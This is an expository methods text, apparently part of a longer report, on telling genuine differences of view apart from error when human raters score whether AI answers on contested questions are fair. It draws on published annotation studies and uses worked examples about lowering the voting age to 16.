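Sirotkina lists five common sources of disagreement between raters. She says better design can resolve four of them: overlapping categories, poor-quality material, a badly designed task, and differences in competence where a correct answer exists. She calls the fifth, disagreement that varies with raters' identities, irreducible. In her view, resolvable and irreducible disagreement lie on a continuum, and a single disagreement often contains both.

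Slips and ambiguous anchors are resolvable sources of disagreement. Shorter sessions and attention checks should reduce slips, and a developer can rewrite the anchor to specify whether a bare mention of immaturity counts as a reason. Missing knowledge is also partly resolvable, because a developer could give raters a list of the main arguments on each side before they start. But if the list leaves out the worry about parents and teachers, raters will agree more closely and won't notice when the AI answer leaves it out too.

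Sirotkina's list has no separate category for different standards of fairness, and researchers handle them in different ways. Forum AI's flowchart sets the standard for each type of prompt before rating starts. Hall would vary the standard by question, expecting neutrality where values compete or the evidence is mixed, and a firm answer where the evidence is overwhelming. He concedes that deciding which questions are settled is "enormously difficult". Stray's question, whether a text fairly represents the rater's own view, lets each rater apply their own standard.

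A rubric that requires equal space for each side will bring raters' scores closer together, but it won't change anyone's mind about whether equal space is fair. A rater who thinks the side with stronger evidence should get more space will still count the reasons as instructed, and the developer will have no record of the objection. That seems acceptable if the developer publishes the standard with the scores, so that readers who reject the standard know what the scores mean.

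Researchers disagree most about how much raters' identity matters. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups' views is not a substantial concern when AI models label data. Sirotkina argues that averaging ratings across groups discards the disagreement that political scientists want to study. Their evidence conflicts less than their conclusions, because Brown and colleagues looked at average agreement by gender, race and education, while Sirotkina looked at political and social differences image by image. Fairness ratings of political answers are closer to Sirotkina's case, so relying on Brown and colleagues' conclusion when choosing a panel of raters would be risky.

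A developer can recruit raters with different stakes in an answer but can't make their stakes equal. A 17-year-old and a 40-year-old will still react differently to a sentence about teenagers' maturity, however carefully the developer words the item on respect. The developer can choose to ask them either how the sentence made them feel or whether it would insult teenagers in general.

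## How can a real difference of view be told apart from error?

Suppose two supporters and two opponents of votes at 16 judge whether eight AI answers give both sides a fair hearing.

| Answers | Both supporters say | Both opponents say |
|---|---|---|
| Two that present both cases well | Yes | Yes |
| Two that present both cases badly | No | No |
| Two that favour votes at 16 | Yes | No |
| Two that favour keeping the age at 18 | No | Yes |

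Alpha is 1.0 within each group, because the two members never disagree, but only 0.35 for all four raters together. Four of the six pairs of raters disagree on each of the four contested answers, so observed disagreement across all eight answers is 0.333. The ratings contain 16 yeses and 16 noes, so expected disagreement is 0.516, and alpha is 1 − 0.333/0.516 = 0.35.

The raters applied two standards with complete consistency, but a developer who saw only the 0.35 might decide that they were careless and retrain them. A supporter and an opponent agree on half the answers, as we would expect by chance from two people who each say yes half the time, so all the agreement above chance is within the groups.

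Consistency doesn't make either standard right, because each group may be calling an answer fair when it likes the conclusion. That is a mistake on a third-person item, even if everyone in the group makes it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies disagreement as noise if it comes from slips or unclear guidelines, and as signal if it comes from raters' own beliefs and experience. Researchers can begin to separate the two by testing whether a disagreement recurs and whether it follows a pattern.

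### Re-rating after a delay

The simplest test is to have the same person score the same answers again, after enough time to forget the first scores. If the two sets of scores match, carelessness is unlikely to explain why that person disagrees with other raters. The test needs no information about groups and works even for a single rater.

*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues that such checks are especially valuable where we expect raters to disagree. According to the paper, no earlier work on labelling hate speech was known to have used them.

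In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters used a five-point scale to score how similar two AI responses were. Their agreement (ordinal alpha) was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. When raters saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order, no rater changed a score by more than a point. The raters probably had stable but different ideas of what it means for two responses to say the same thing. Staying within a point is a lenient test, though, because a rater who only ever gave 3s and 4s would always pass it.

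Re-rating can also pick up changes that have nothing to do with slips. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Each rater's new scores correlated only moderately with their old ones, but the two raters' new scores correlated at 0.678 with each other. In the first round, no pair of raters had exceeded 0.24. The two may have come to interpret the scale the same way between rounds. Some of the texts also had very large gaps between raters in the first round, and extreme gaps tend to shrink on a second measurement whatever the raters do. A developer who wants to measure stability should therefore pick the answers at random and keep the instructions the same between rounds.

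A rater who wrongly believes that 1 is the best score will repeat the mistake when rating again, so a re-rating test will miss it. Asking for reasons helps to catch this kind of error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analysed a dataset called VariErr. To build it, four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. Two months later, the same four people judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

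The odds that a label departed from the consensus were nine times higher on ambiguous sentences than on clear ones, but the odds that raters later rejected their own label were about a third lower. People who disagreed with the consensus on ambiguous sentences usually stood by their reasoning. Chew and colleagues used the labels themselves to identify which sentences were ambiguous, so these results may be partly circular.

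### Agreement within and between groups

Once raters have proved consistent, a developer can check whether their disagreement follows a known division, such as their position on the voting age. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, calculate a group association index for this purpose:

index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

An index of 1 means that group membership makes no difference to agreement. Above 1, members agree with each other more than with outsiders. Below 1, they agree more with outsiders, which suggests that the group label does not capture what divides the raters. In the eight-answer example, agreement above chance is 1.0 within the groups and 0 between them, so the index is undefined. The ratio is also unstable when agreement above chance between groups is close to zero, so it is safer to report both figures alongside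 the index.

An index above 1 may also be luck. A permutation test checks this by asking how often random groups would do as well:

1. Calculate the index for the real groups.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the raters, leaving each rater's scores together.
3. Calculate the index again, and repeat thousands of times.
4. Find the share of shuffles with an index at least as high as the real one.

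If the share is below 5%, researchers usually call the result significant. Keeping each rater's scores together matters because 350 ratings from one person are not 350 independent pieces of evidence about that person's group.

Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the method to 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke an AI chatbot. Each of 104 American raters had judged every conversation for 16 kinds of safety problem, including unfair bias and political endorsement. A conversation counted as unsafe if the rater flagged any of these problems. Neither age nor gender produced a significant index by itself, but some combinations of race and gender did.

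| Group | Alpha within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men and White women had opposite results, which can't be seen in the index of 0.91 for White raters as a whole. Even White men had an alpha of only 0.218 among themselves, so grouping raters this way leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. White men also chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, so they may agree with each other because they share a high threshold for calling anything unsafe rather than a view of particular conversations.

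Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate disagreement worth keeping from disagreement a developer would want to remove. If one group's members had all received poor training, they would agree with each other and differ from everyone else, just as people with a shared outlook would.

Some statistical models try to separate real differences of view from error automatically. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about raters' backgrounds to filter out unreliable ratings while keeping systematic differences between groups. It recovered the right labels better than traditional methods did, but the test used synthetic data, where the researchers knew which disagreements were real because they had put them there.

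### Splitting the variance

Comparing groups doesn't show how much of the disagreement is due to slips, strictness or individual opinion. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, estimates these sources of variance together. For raters in two political camps, the formula is

σ²(score) = σ²(answer) + σ²(group) + σ²(rater) + σ²(answer × group) + σ²(answer × rater) + σ²(residual)

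The answer component measures how much the answers differ in the raters' judgement. The group and rater components measure general strictness, the tendency of a group or a person to give lower scores to all answers. The two interaction components measure reactions to particular answers, either shared by a group or specific to one person. The residual measures how much a person's score changes when they score the same answer again.

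Suppose 20 supporters and 20 opponents of letting 16-year-olds vote score 200 answers from 1 to 5, then score them again a month later. We first subtract each rater's average from their scores, to remove differences in strictness, and then compare different kinds of pairs of scores.

| Scores compared | Average squared gap | Half the gap | Component it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rater, same answer, a month apart | 0.5 | 0.25 | Residual: 0.25 |
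| Two raters from one camp, same answer | 1.0 | 0.50 | Answer × rater: 0.25 |
| Raters from different camps, same answer | 1.6 | 0.80 | Answer × group: 0.30 |
| Same rater, different answers | 2.4 | 1.20 | Answer: 0.40 |

We halve each gap because the difference between two independent scores has twice the variance of one score. Each row adds one source of variance to those in the row above, so subtracting the row above isolates that source. If the raters' averages give a variance of 0.05 for group strictness and 0.15 for individual strictness, the total is 1.40.

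Only the residual, 18% of the total, comes from raters contradicting themselves, but a developer who treated everything except the answer component as error would dismiss 71% (1.00 of the 1.40). The largest source of disagreement is answer × group (0.30), where the camps react differently to particular answers. Without the second round of ratings, the developer could not have separated personal reactions from slips, and the two would have appeared as a single residual of 0.50.

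Chew and colleagues similarly analysed whether the four raters in the VariErr study accepted one another's labels. They argue that if everyone is trying to reach the same truth, most of the variance should come from the sentences, since some are harder than others. If people have different standards, more should come from the raters and from particular pairings of raters. They conclude that different standards explain the labels better.

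Their figures support this less clearly than they suggest. On the model's scale, the variance was 0.94 for sentences, 0.23 for pairings and 0.02 for the people who wrote the labels. It was largest, at 1.16, for the people who judged the labels, but this could just mean that some accepted labels more readily than others. The pairings also included people judging their own work, which could make some pairs look more like-minded. With only four raters, all the figures for people are rough.

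### Removing self-inconsistency from evaluation scores

Developers often test an automated classifier by comparing its verdicts with the majority label. This gives the classifier no credit for agreeing with the minority, but comparing its verdicts with every individual rating would penalise it for raters' slips. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) instead estimate each rater's primary label, the one the rater would choose most often if they could judge the same text many times without remembering their earlier answers.

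Their method starts from the rate at which raters contradict themselves. Let *p* be the chance that a rater gives something other than their primary label. On a yes-or-no item, two ratings by the same person differ when exactly one of them is a departure of this kind, so the self-contradiction rate is

*r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

and therefore

*p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2

Gordon and colleagues used over 100,000 repeated ratings from Jigsaw, a Google unit that collected judgements of whether online comments were toxic. On comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a *p* of 0.176. If six out of ten raters call a comment toxic, the estimated share whose primary label is toxic is (0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176), or 65%. The paper gives 54% toxic and 28% non-toxic because it sets aside the remaining 18% as departures, but the ratio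 is the same. Raters' inconsistency made the split look slightly more even than it was, but about a third of raters still disagree with the majority after the correction.

The researchers then tested a toxicity classifier against the estimated primary labels using ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a toxic comment above a non-toxic one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.97 against majority labels but only 0.73 against primary labels. Even a hypothetical classifier that always matched the majority would score 0.73 against primary labels. Without the correction for raters' inconsistency, it would score 0.70, so self-contradiction explains only a small part of the disagreement on this task.

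However, the correction is incomplete. For 577 comments, at least one person had given three or more ratings, so the researchers could compare their estimates with those people's usual ratings. The method closed only 27% of the gap in accuracy and 36% of the gap in ROC AUC, so some of the remaining disagreement may be noise.

Raters can also contradict themselves without making a mistake. Gordon and colleagues point out that someone may notice different parts of an article on different days and reasonably reach different verdicts. A rater who is torn over whether the voting-age reply treats opponents fairly might accept either label, but the method would treat one of them as a departure to remove.

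### Rasch models and strict raters

Some raters are consistently stricter than others, which matters when different raters score different answers. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), one of six people labelled 34% to 37% of TikTok material anti-immigrant in two successive phases, while the other five labelled between 16% and 29%.

Rasch models, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, estimate each rater's severity together with the position of each text on a common scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a version with four terms:

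log odds of choosing response *k* over response *k* − 1 = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is how hateful the text is, δ is how hard the item is to endorse, α is the rater's severity, and τ is how hard it is to move from one response to the next. Suppose a rater with a severity of 0 is equally likely to call a comment "disrespectful" or "strongly disrespectful". For a rater with a severity of 1, the odds of choosing the harsher label for the same comment fall to 0.37 to 1, which is a 27% chance when choosing between those two labels. Contrary to what many readers would expect, a more severe rater in this study is slower to flag a text.

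The texts were people's social media comments, not AI answers. They came from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people rated about 50,000 comments on ten items. One item asked whether the comment was respectful towards the group it discussed, with five options from "strongly disrespectful" to "strongly respectful". On 70 comments with more than 200 ratings each, agreement among human raters had an alpha of 0.81 for respect, compared with 0.54 for whether a comment described a group as inferior or superior. Agreement among nine AI models had an alpha of 0.87 for respect.

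These results show that ordinary people can agree well about respect when the texts differ enough. The corpus was designed to measure speech ranging from supportive comments to calls for genocide. Because of the prevalence effect, alpha would probably be much lower on a chatbot's mostly polite answers.

Sachdeva and Boudol then placed the AI raters on the scale set by the human ratings. All nine flagged hateful features more readily than the median human rater. But in 30 of 90 combinations of AI rater and item, the AI was significantly more or less ready to flag comments than its overall severity predicted. The models tended to be more ready than expected to apply the general label "hate speech", and less ready to say that a comment dehumanised a group or called for genocide.

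The group a comment targeted also affected ratings, significantly so in 82 of 126 combinations of AI rater and target group. All nine models were more likely than expected to flag comments about Muslims, and most were less likely to flag comments about gay people. These interactions were measured only for AI raters, but the paper cites earlier work in which human raters labelled comments differently when the target was a group they identified with.

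Adjusting all of a rater's scores by the same amount can correct for uniform strictness, but not for an interaction, where the rater's strictness depends on which side an answer favours. In the eight-answer example, all four raters are equally strict overall, since each says yes four times. A basic Rasch model would therefore give them the same severity and treat their consistent split as misfit. Adding a term for how each rater responds to the favoured side would reveal the pattern, but only if someone has thought to record which side each answer favours.

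A rater's severity may reflect a real difference of view. One rater may consistently think that a short summary of the opposing case does not give that case a fair hearing. Adjusting that rater's scores for severity would remove this opinion from the results.

Rasch models can also reveal problems that alpha misses. The AI raters agreed well enough on whether a comment called for violence (alpha = 0.76), but the five response options did not mark five increasing degrees of violence. The step up to "strongly agree" should need a more violent comment than the step up to "agree", and the estimated thresholds did not follow that order.

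### Justice climate strength

The methods so far are meant to explain disagreement. Organisational psychologists also use the amount of disagreement as a variable. They define a work group's "justice climate" as its members' average judgement of how fairly the group is treated, and the climate's "strength" as how closely members agree around that average. They usually measure strength by the standard deviation of the members' scores, where a smaller spread means a stronger climate.

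If everyone on one team rates their manager 3 out of 5 for fairness, and another team splits evenly between 1s and 5s, the averages are the same, but the second manager may have favourites. Jason Colquitt (whose fairness questionnaire Binkyte adapted for AI systems), Raymond Noe and Christine Jackson published a study of manufacturing teams in 2002. Teams that rated their treatment as fairer on average performed better and had less absenteeism, and these relationships were stronger where members agreed about how fair it was.

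A developer could record the spread of fairness scores for each AI answer in the same way, and test whether a wide spread predicts complaints or lost trust. The comparison is imperfect because colleagues deal with the same manager for years and discuss their experiences, while raters usually work alone on texts they see only once. The developer would still need re-rating to tell different standards from carelessness.

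### Small panels and lone dissenters

The four raters in the eight-answer example seem to split clearly into two camps, but the example could never pass a permutation test because four raters can form two pairs in only three ways. The real grouping would therefore rank first by chance at least one time in three. Three raters per group allow ten divisions, so the best possible result is one in ten. Four per group allow 35, making this the smallest equal group size at which a perfect split could reach the usual 5% level. Real ratings are much noisier, so a developer would need far more than eight people. The chatbot study's finding about White men rests on only nine raters.

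Testing many groupings can also produce apparent differences by chance. If a developer tests ten unrelated groupings that make no difference, the chance that at least one appears significant at the 5% level is about 40%. Prabhakaran and colleagues limited how many combinations they explored for this reason, and they also corrected for multiple tests. In their main analysis of the chatbot conversations, only White men's index and Latine women's agreement with other raters remained significant after the correction.

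Sorting raters into camps by their scores and then testing whether each camp agrees internally is even worse, because the sorting guarantees that it will. Shuffling raters between camps at random doesn't fix this, since it compares the best division the developer could find with random ones. The safest approach is to choose the groups before seeing any scores, for instance by asking raters where they stand on the voting age. A developer who discovers a division later can use half of the answers to find the camps and the other half to test them.

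None of this helps when the rater who disagrees belongs to no group. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new rater joined two experienced ones in the third round and marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while the other two marked 30.0% and 24.7%. Exact agreement among the three fell to 39%, and the newcomer's AC1 with each colleague was close to zero. The newcomer may have misunderstood the guidelines or noticed stigma that the others had learned to overlook, and the agreement figures are compatible with both explanations.

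Statistical corrections work especially badly for raters whose opinions are stable but unusual. For datasets without repeated ratings, Gordon and colleagues estimate each person's primary label from the answers of similar raters, and they concede that this handles such opinions poorly. Even their version for repeated ratings pools self-contradictions across people. If one rater in ten calls an answer unfair and the pooled chance of departing from a primary label is 10% or more, the formula reduces the dissenting share to zero.

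The obvious remedy is to re-test that rater. Suppose she calls five of 50 answers unfair that everyone else calls fair, and when she rates the same answers a month later, she again picks out five. If she had chosen at random both times, the two sets would have 0.5 answers in common on average. If they have four in common, she isn't guessing. She may still have misread the anchor, so the developer should ask for her reasons. Anyone can check a reason such as "It never mentions that parents could sway a 16-year-old's vote" against the answer, however many raters missed it.

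## Do clearer rubrics and rater training raise agreement, and at what cost?

Detailed rules can raise agreement a great deal, but a high alpha doesn't show that the rules were responsible, because the developer may have hand-picked the raters or the texts may have been easy. The most useful studies change the instructions, the training or the raters and keep the texts the same. The main studies of this kind used human-written text, such as tweets and news articles, so they are only indirect evidence about AI answers.

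### Imposing a standard or inviting an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive instructions, which tell raters to apply one standard set out in the guidelines, from descriptive instructions, which invite raters to give their own view.

To compare them, the researchers recruited 60 people in the UK through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The researchers took these from an older dataset, choosing only posts on which the original three raters had split two to one.

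| Group | Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Control | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | The same question as the control group, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Only the detailed guidelines raised agreement. The control group, which was given a formal question with a short definition, disagreed about as much as people who were giving their own opinions, and on much the same posts. The prevalence effect doesn't explain the gap, because the figures imply that the less common label made up 17% to 21% of labels in all three groups.

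The experiment measured whether people could apply the criteria consistently, but it didn't test whether the criteria captured what makes a post hateful. It also tested only one set of guidelines, so it can't show which parts worked.

### Twenty-four definitions of bias

In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) varied the definition instead. They asked 354 Americans to rate news articles for linguistic, gender, political and context bias. For each category they wrote three definitions that target different things, each in a short and a long version, for 24 in all. Each person received one random definition per category and rated six of 300 articles, using a six-point scale to show how strongly they agreed that an article contained a given kind of bias.

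The three definitions of linguistic bias covered slanted word choice, grammar that changes who seems responsible for an action, and demeaning labels. A rater applying the word-choice definition could object to the voting-age reply because it uses "point out" for supporters and "feel" for opponents, while a rater applying the demeaning-labels definition would find nothing wrong.

Four AI models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two small open models) rated all 300 articles under every definition. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest average ratings across definitions, in points on the six-point scale.

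| Category | Gap for people | Gap for the AI models | People's alpha under the same definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | 0.84 | 1.08 to 1.47 | 0.17 |
| Context | 0.21 | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Gender | 0.34 | 0.06 to 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Political | 0.19 | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.56 |

Definitions with the same name therefore produced different ratings of the same articles, and the models' ratings usually changed more with the definition than people's did. (The 0.06 comes from a model that detected almost no gender bias under any definition.) If a developer rewrites a rubric, an AI grader's scores will probably change more than people's.

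But the choice of definition explained at most 4.4% of the variance in people's ratings, and people who had read the same definition still disagreed widely, with an alpha of 0.39 across all four categories. That figure probably overstates their agreement, because it also reflects that they generally found more context bias than gender bias. Within three of the four categories, alpha was below 0.2.

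Longer definitions raised agreement only slightly, from an alpha of 0.35 to 0.40. Detail helped much more in the hate speech experiment, but the two studies added different kinds of detail. Wessel and colleagues' long definitions explained the same idea at greater length and deliberately left out edge cases and examples of what doesn't count. Röttger and colleagues advise that guidelines give clear instructions for choosing between labels. The most likely explanation is that agreement rises when a rule settles borderline cases, and that further explanation of the general idea adds little. Nobody has tested this directly, and the difference may also come from the tasks, since it is easier to agree on a yes-or-no label for a tweet than on a six-point rating of a whole article.

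The raters' politics shifted their average ratings by less than 0.1 points, but partisan reactions to left-leaning and right-leaning outlets could have cancelled out in those averages.

### Crowds and trained students

Trained raters agree more than crowds about media bias, although it is unclear how much of the difference comes from training. In *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022) had eight trained raters label 1,700 sentences from American news that crowd workers had already labelled. Alpha for whether a sentence was biased was 0.39 among the trained raters and 0.21 in the crowd.

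The trained raters, whom the researchers call experts, were master's students with grades in the top 20% and at least six months' experience working on media bias. They had much fuller guidelines, instructions not to rush and weekly group discussions for their first three weeks. They handed in their labels before each discussion and then had to explain them. The researchers kept labels only from raters who could explain their choices, and discarded all of one rater's work. The raters, the training, the guidelines and the filtering all changed at once, so the rise of 0.18 doesn't show the effect of training alone.

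By majority vote, the students also labelled fewer sentences biased than the crowd did (44% against 60%). One aim of the training was to teach them to separate bias from language that is merely polarising. We can't tell from agreement figures whether they became better at spotting bias or learned the researchers' narrower idea of it.

An earlier paper, *Towards A Reliable Ground-Truth For Biased Language Detection* (2021), reports an alpha of 0.10 for workers from Mechanical Turk and 0.14 for workers from Prolific, a rival service, against 0.42 for two trained raters. It attributes the crowd workers' low agreement to their poor understanding of media bias. *An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias* (2021) adds that crowd workers struggle with the concept even when they have detailed instructions. But Röttger and colleagues' raters, who were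 also Mechanical Turk workers, reached 0.78, so crowd workers can apply detailed rules to at least some concepts. Slanted wording may be harder to write rules for than hate speech. Even the trained students' 0.39 is far below Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.667.

### Rewriting the fair-hearing item

Suppose a form asks raters to score, from 1 to 5, whether an answer "gives opposing views a fair hearing". The supporter, the opponent and the undecided rater gave the voting-age reply a 4, a 1 and a 2. A developer who wants closer scores could start by splitting the item into things that raters can point to in the text:

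- Does the answer state the opposing position?
- How many reasons does it give for that position?
- How many of those reasons does it develop with evidence, an example or an explanation?

The reply states the opponents' position and gives one reason, immaturity. All three raters could agree on this, whatever they think of the reply. They may still disagree about whether the reason is developed. The rubric's developer should base the anchors on such disputes, and might rule, for example, that a bare assertion names a reason but doesn't develop it. The counterargument item in the Delft thesis had no such ruling on whether speakers must name the position they are rebutting.

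*Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a way to get these rulings from the raters themselves. Software picks out cases where people disagree, rather than cases that everyone finds unclear, and asks the raters to explain their criteria to each other. They then write a guideline that would settle both the current case and similar ones in future.

Examples are most useful at the boundaries between scores. Wessel and colleagues found that, for three of their four categories, the definition made the most difference to articles in the middle of the scale. An example of a terrible answer helps nobody decide between a 2 and a 3. The rewritten item might look like this, with the rater scoring whichever side the answer treats least fully:

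| Score | Anchor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves out the position | The answer never mentions opponents. |
| 2 | States the position or names a reason, but develops no reason | "Opponents feel that teenagers are not mature enough." |
| 3 | Develops one reason | "Opponents argue that parents could sway a 16-year-old's vote, because most 16-year-olds still live at home." |
| 4 | Develops two or more reasons, but fewer than for another side | Two developed reasons against, three in favour |
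| 5 | Develops two or more reasons, and as many as for any other side | Three developed reasons on each side |

Under these anchors the voting-age reply gets a 2, and the three raters have little room to disagree.

The form should also sort prompts by type before scoring, as Forum AI's flowchart does, so that raters can mark the item not applicable when a user has asked for a one-sided speech.

The last preparation is calibration, in which raters score practice answers and compare their scores with agreed ones. The best evidence that such training helps comes from grant applications. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, randomly chose which of 75 public health professors would watch an 11-minute video about a nine-point scale used by the US National Institutes of Health. The video explained what each score means and gave viewers practice proposals with the correct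 answers. Those who watched it chose the correct score 74% of the time, compared with 35% for the others, and their ICC was 0.89, compared with 0.61. Even reviewers who had served on many panels benefited.

However, the test had only four questions, so the 95% intervals are very wide (0.71 to 0.99 with the video and 0.32 to 0.96 without). The professors also never read a proposal. They matched scores to descriptions taken word for word from the scale, which they couldn't look at. The result shows that people often don't know what the numbers mean. A developer could partly fix this by printing the anchors next to the item.

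Training has done less for agreement on real work. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* reports a randomised trial in which reviewers who received individual feedback agreed no more than those who received a general report. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a trial at the British Medical Journal in which training improved reviews, but the improvement didn't seem to last. In *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*, trained doctors judged medical reports with a manual that its designers had tested and revised, but their reliability on the main criterion was only fair.

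A developer should therefore repeat the calibration during a long project. It should measure agreement on new answers that raters score alone, since high agreement on the practice answers may only mean that raters remember them.

### Which disagreements does discussion settle?

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) asked crowd workers to judge whether Amazon product reviews were sarcastic and, in a second task, whether sentences stated that a person had lived or died in a place. The second task had official guidelines and, for most of the sentences, a known right answer.

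Workers first labelled the texts alone. The researchers then put them in groups of three in which one worker disagreed with the other two, and each group discussed the case under pseudonyms in two rounds of text chat. Afterwards each worker privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable".

Discussion made individual workers more accurate on the task with right answers. Two smaller groups reconsidered their labels without discussion, one of them after seeing who had disagreed, and neither improved detectably. *Cicero* (2018) reports a larger effect on a word-association task, where several turns of argument raised individual accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%. These results suggest that discussion would also help fairness raters correct slips and notice sentences they had overlooked.

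Groups settled cases less often when workers blamed the disagreement on the concept itself. In the study's statistical model, the odds of settling a case were about a quarter as high when everyone in the group blamed a fuzzy definition as when nobody did, and about a ninth as high when everyone said that the answer depended on personal taste. The workers named these causes after the discussion, so some may have blamed taste because they had failed to agree. Groups still settled the sarcasm cases about as often as the others, so discussion can work on subjective tasks.

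Beher, Treml and Wintle (2025), in *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories*, also found that discussion settled most differences. Five people classified 21 research papers on conservation, first alone and then as a group, when they could revise their labels. The most common causes of disagreement were mistakes, such as missing something in the text, followed by different interpretations and unclear categories. The organisers told raters they didn't have to agree, and asked them to point to evidence in the text and check that their reasoning matched earlier decisions.

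The same questions would work for fair hearing. If the supporter missed the sentence about immaturity, the opponent can point to it and the supporter can correct the score. If they disagree about whether one reason is enough to meet the anchor, someone has to adjudicate, which means deciding what the label or the rule should be. The adjudicator should apply the ruling to every answer with the same problem, since changing only the disputed score would leave the others under the old reading. If both raters accept the ruling as a rule but still disagree about whether it is fair, more discussion is unlikely to help, and they should be free to say so.

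### How agreement can rise for the wrong reasons

The rewritten item is easier to apply because it covers less. For example, an answer might report that opponents of votes at 16 worry about the cost of extra ballot papers, because councils would have to pay for them, and about queues, because more people would turn up. This develops two reasons, so every rater who follows the anchors would give it at least a 4. An opponent could apply the anchors correctly and still think the answer makes their side look ridiculous.

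The developer could fix the rule by counting only reasons that opponents themselves offer. Raters would then need a list of those reasons, and agreement would rise because the developer, by writing the list, would have made the hardest decision for them.

The top anchor also requires raters to reward equal treatment, even if they think the space a view gets should depend on the evidence for it. If another developer wrote a top anchor based on evidence, both developers could report high alphas for "fair hearing" while measuring different things, much as Wessel and colleagues' three definitions of "linguistic bias" measured different things.

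A developer can check for this by asking a separate group of people, drawn from each side of the issue, whether the same answers represent their views fairly. If the group finds answers that score 4 or 5 under the rule no fairer than answers that score 2, the rule has made the ratings more reliable but less valid.

Choosing like-minded raters can raise agreement without any change to the rule. In the eight-answer example with two supporters and two opponents, dismissing both opponents would raise alpha from 0.35 to 1.0. *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (2020) found a milder form of this effect among real experts. Three science experts and three journalism experts rated the credibility of 50 articles, and each group agreed internally much more than crowd workers did. But the science experts gave the lowest average ratings of any group and the journalism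 experts the highest. Hiring only one kind of expert would have produced high agreement and hidden this difference.

Calibration can accidentally become this kind of selection. If the opponent gives a practice answer a 1 where the agreed score is a 2, the developer might drop them for failing the test. It would be better for the developer to ask for their reasons first, since they may have understood the anchor and rejected it. The developer should remove only raters who keep misapplying the rule. A rater who objects to the rule but still applies it is useful, and the developer should record the objection.

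Discussion can also produce conformity. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier studies in which separate panels discussed the same submission. Agreement rose within each panel, but agreement between panels didn't improve and often fell. Suppose the three raters on each of two panels score an answer 2, 3 and 4. Raters from different panels then differ by 0.9 points on average. If discussion brings everyone on one panel to a 2 and everyone on the other to a 4, each panel agrees perfectly, but raters from different panels now differ by 2 points.

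Stelmakh and colleagues tested whether the first speaker was the cause. For 1,544 borderline submissions to a machine learning conference, they asked either the most positive or the most negative reviewer to start the discussion, and this made no difference to the decisions. One of the earlier studies suggests that the cause is instead how each panel discusses what the scores mean. If so, written anchors should help, because panels would have less need to invent their own.

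Raters may also agree more after discussion because of pressure from the majority or from senior people. Schaekermann and colleagues say that their procedure discouraged groupthink, because groups that began with two workers against one ended in the majority's favour no more than half the time. But the other outcomes included unresolved cases, so the majority could still have won most of the cases that ended in agreement. In Beher and colleagues' study, the lead author was one of the raters and also ran the discussions, and the other four raters were students. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes a funder whose scientists and patients gave closer scores after discussion, though people involved raised concerns about a perceived hierarchy among reviewers.

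A developer can guard against conformity by calculating alpha from the scores raters gave before the discussion. Having a second panel rate some of the same answers would show whether the discussion had brought raters closer to a standard that other people share.

### The case for a rule that people can contest

The best defence of strict rules is that people need to be able to apply a public standard and argue with it. If raters score answers by instinct, a company whose chatbot fails can't find out why, and a voter who thinks the test is slanted has nothing specific to criticise. With the anchors in the table, an opponent of votes at 16 can point out that an answer about ballot papers and queues would earn a 4, and ask the developer to change the rule. Röttger and colleagues similarly argue that written guidelines let people review and challenge the belief they contain, and that disagreement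 between raters is then a sign that someone has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work.

They also warn that somebody has to choose the belief, and may disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in the choice. The defence is therefore much stronger when people from each side help write the rule and the developer publishes it in full, which Forum AI has not done with its flowcharts.

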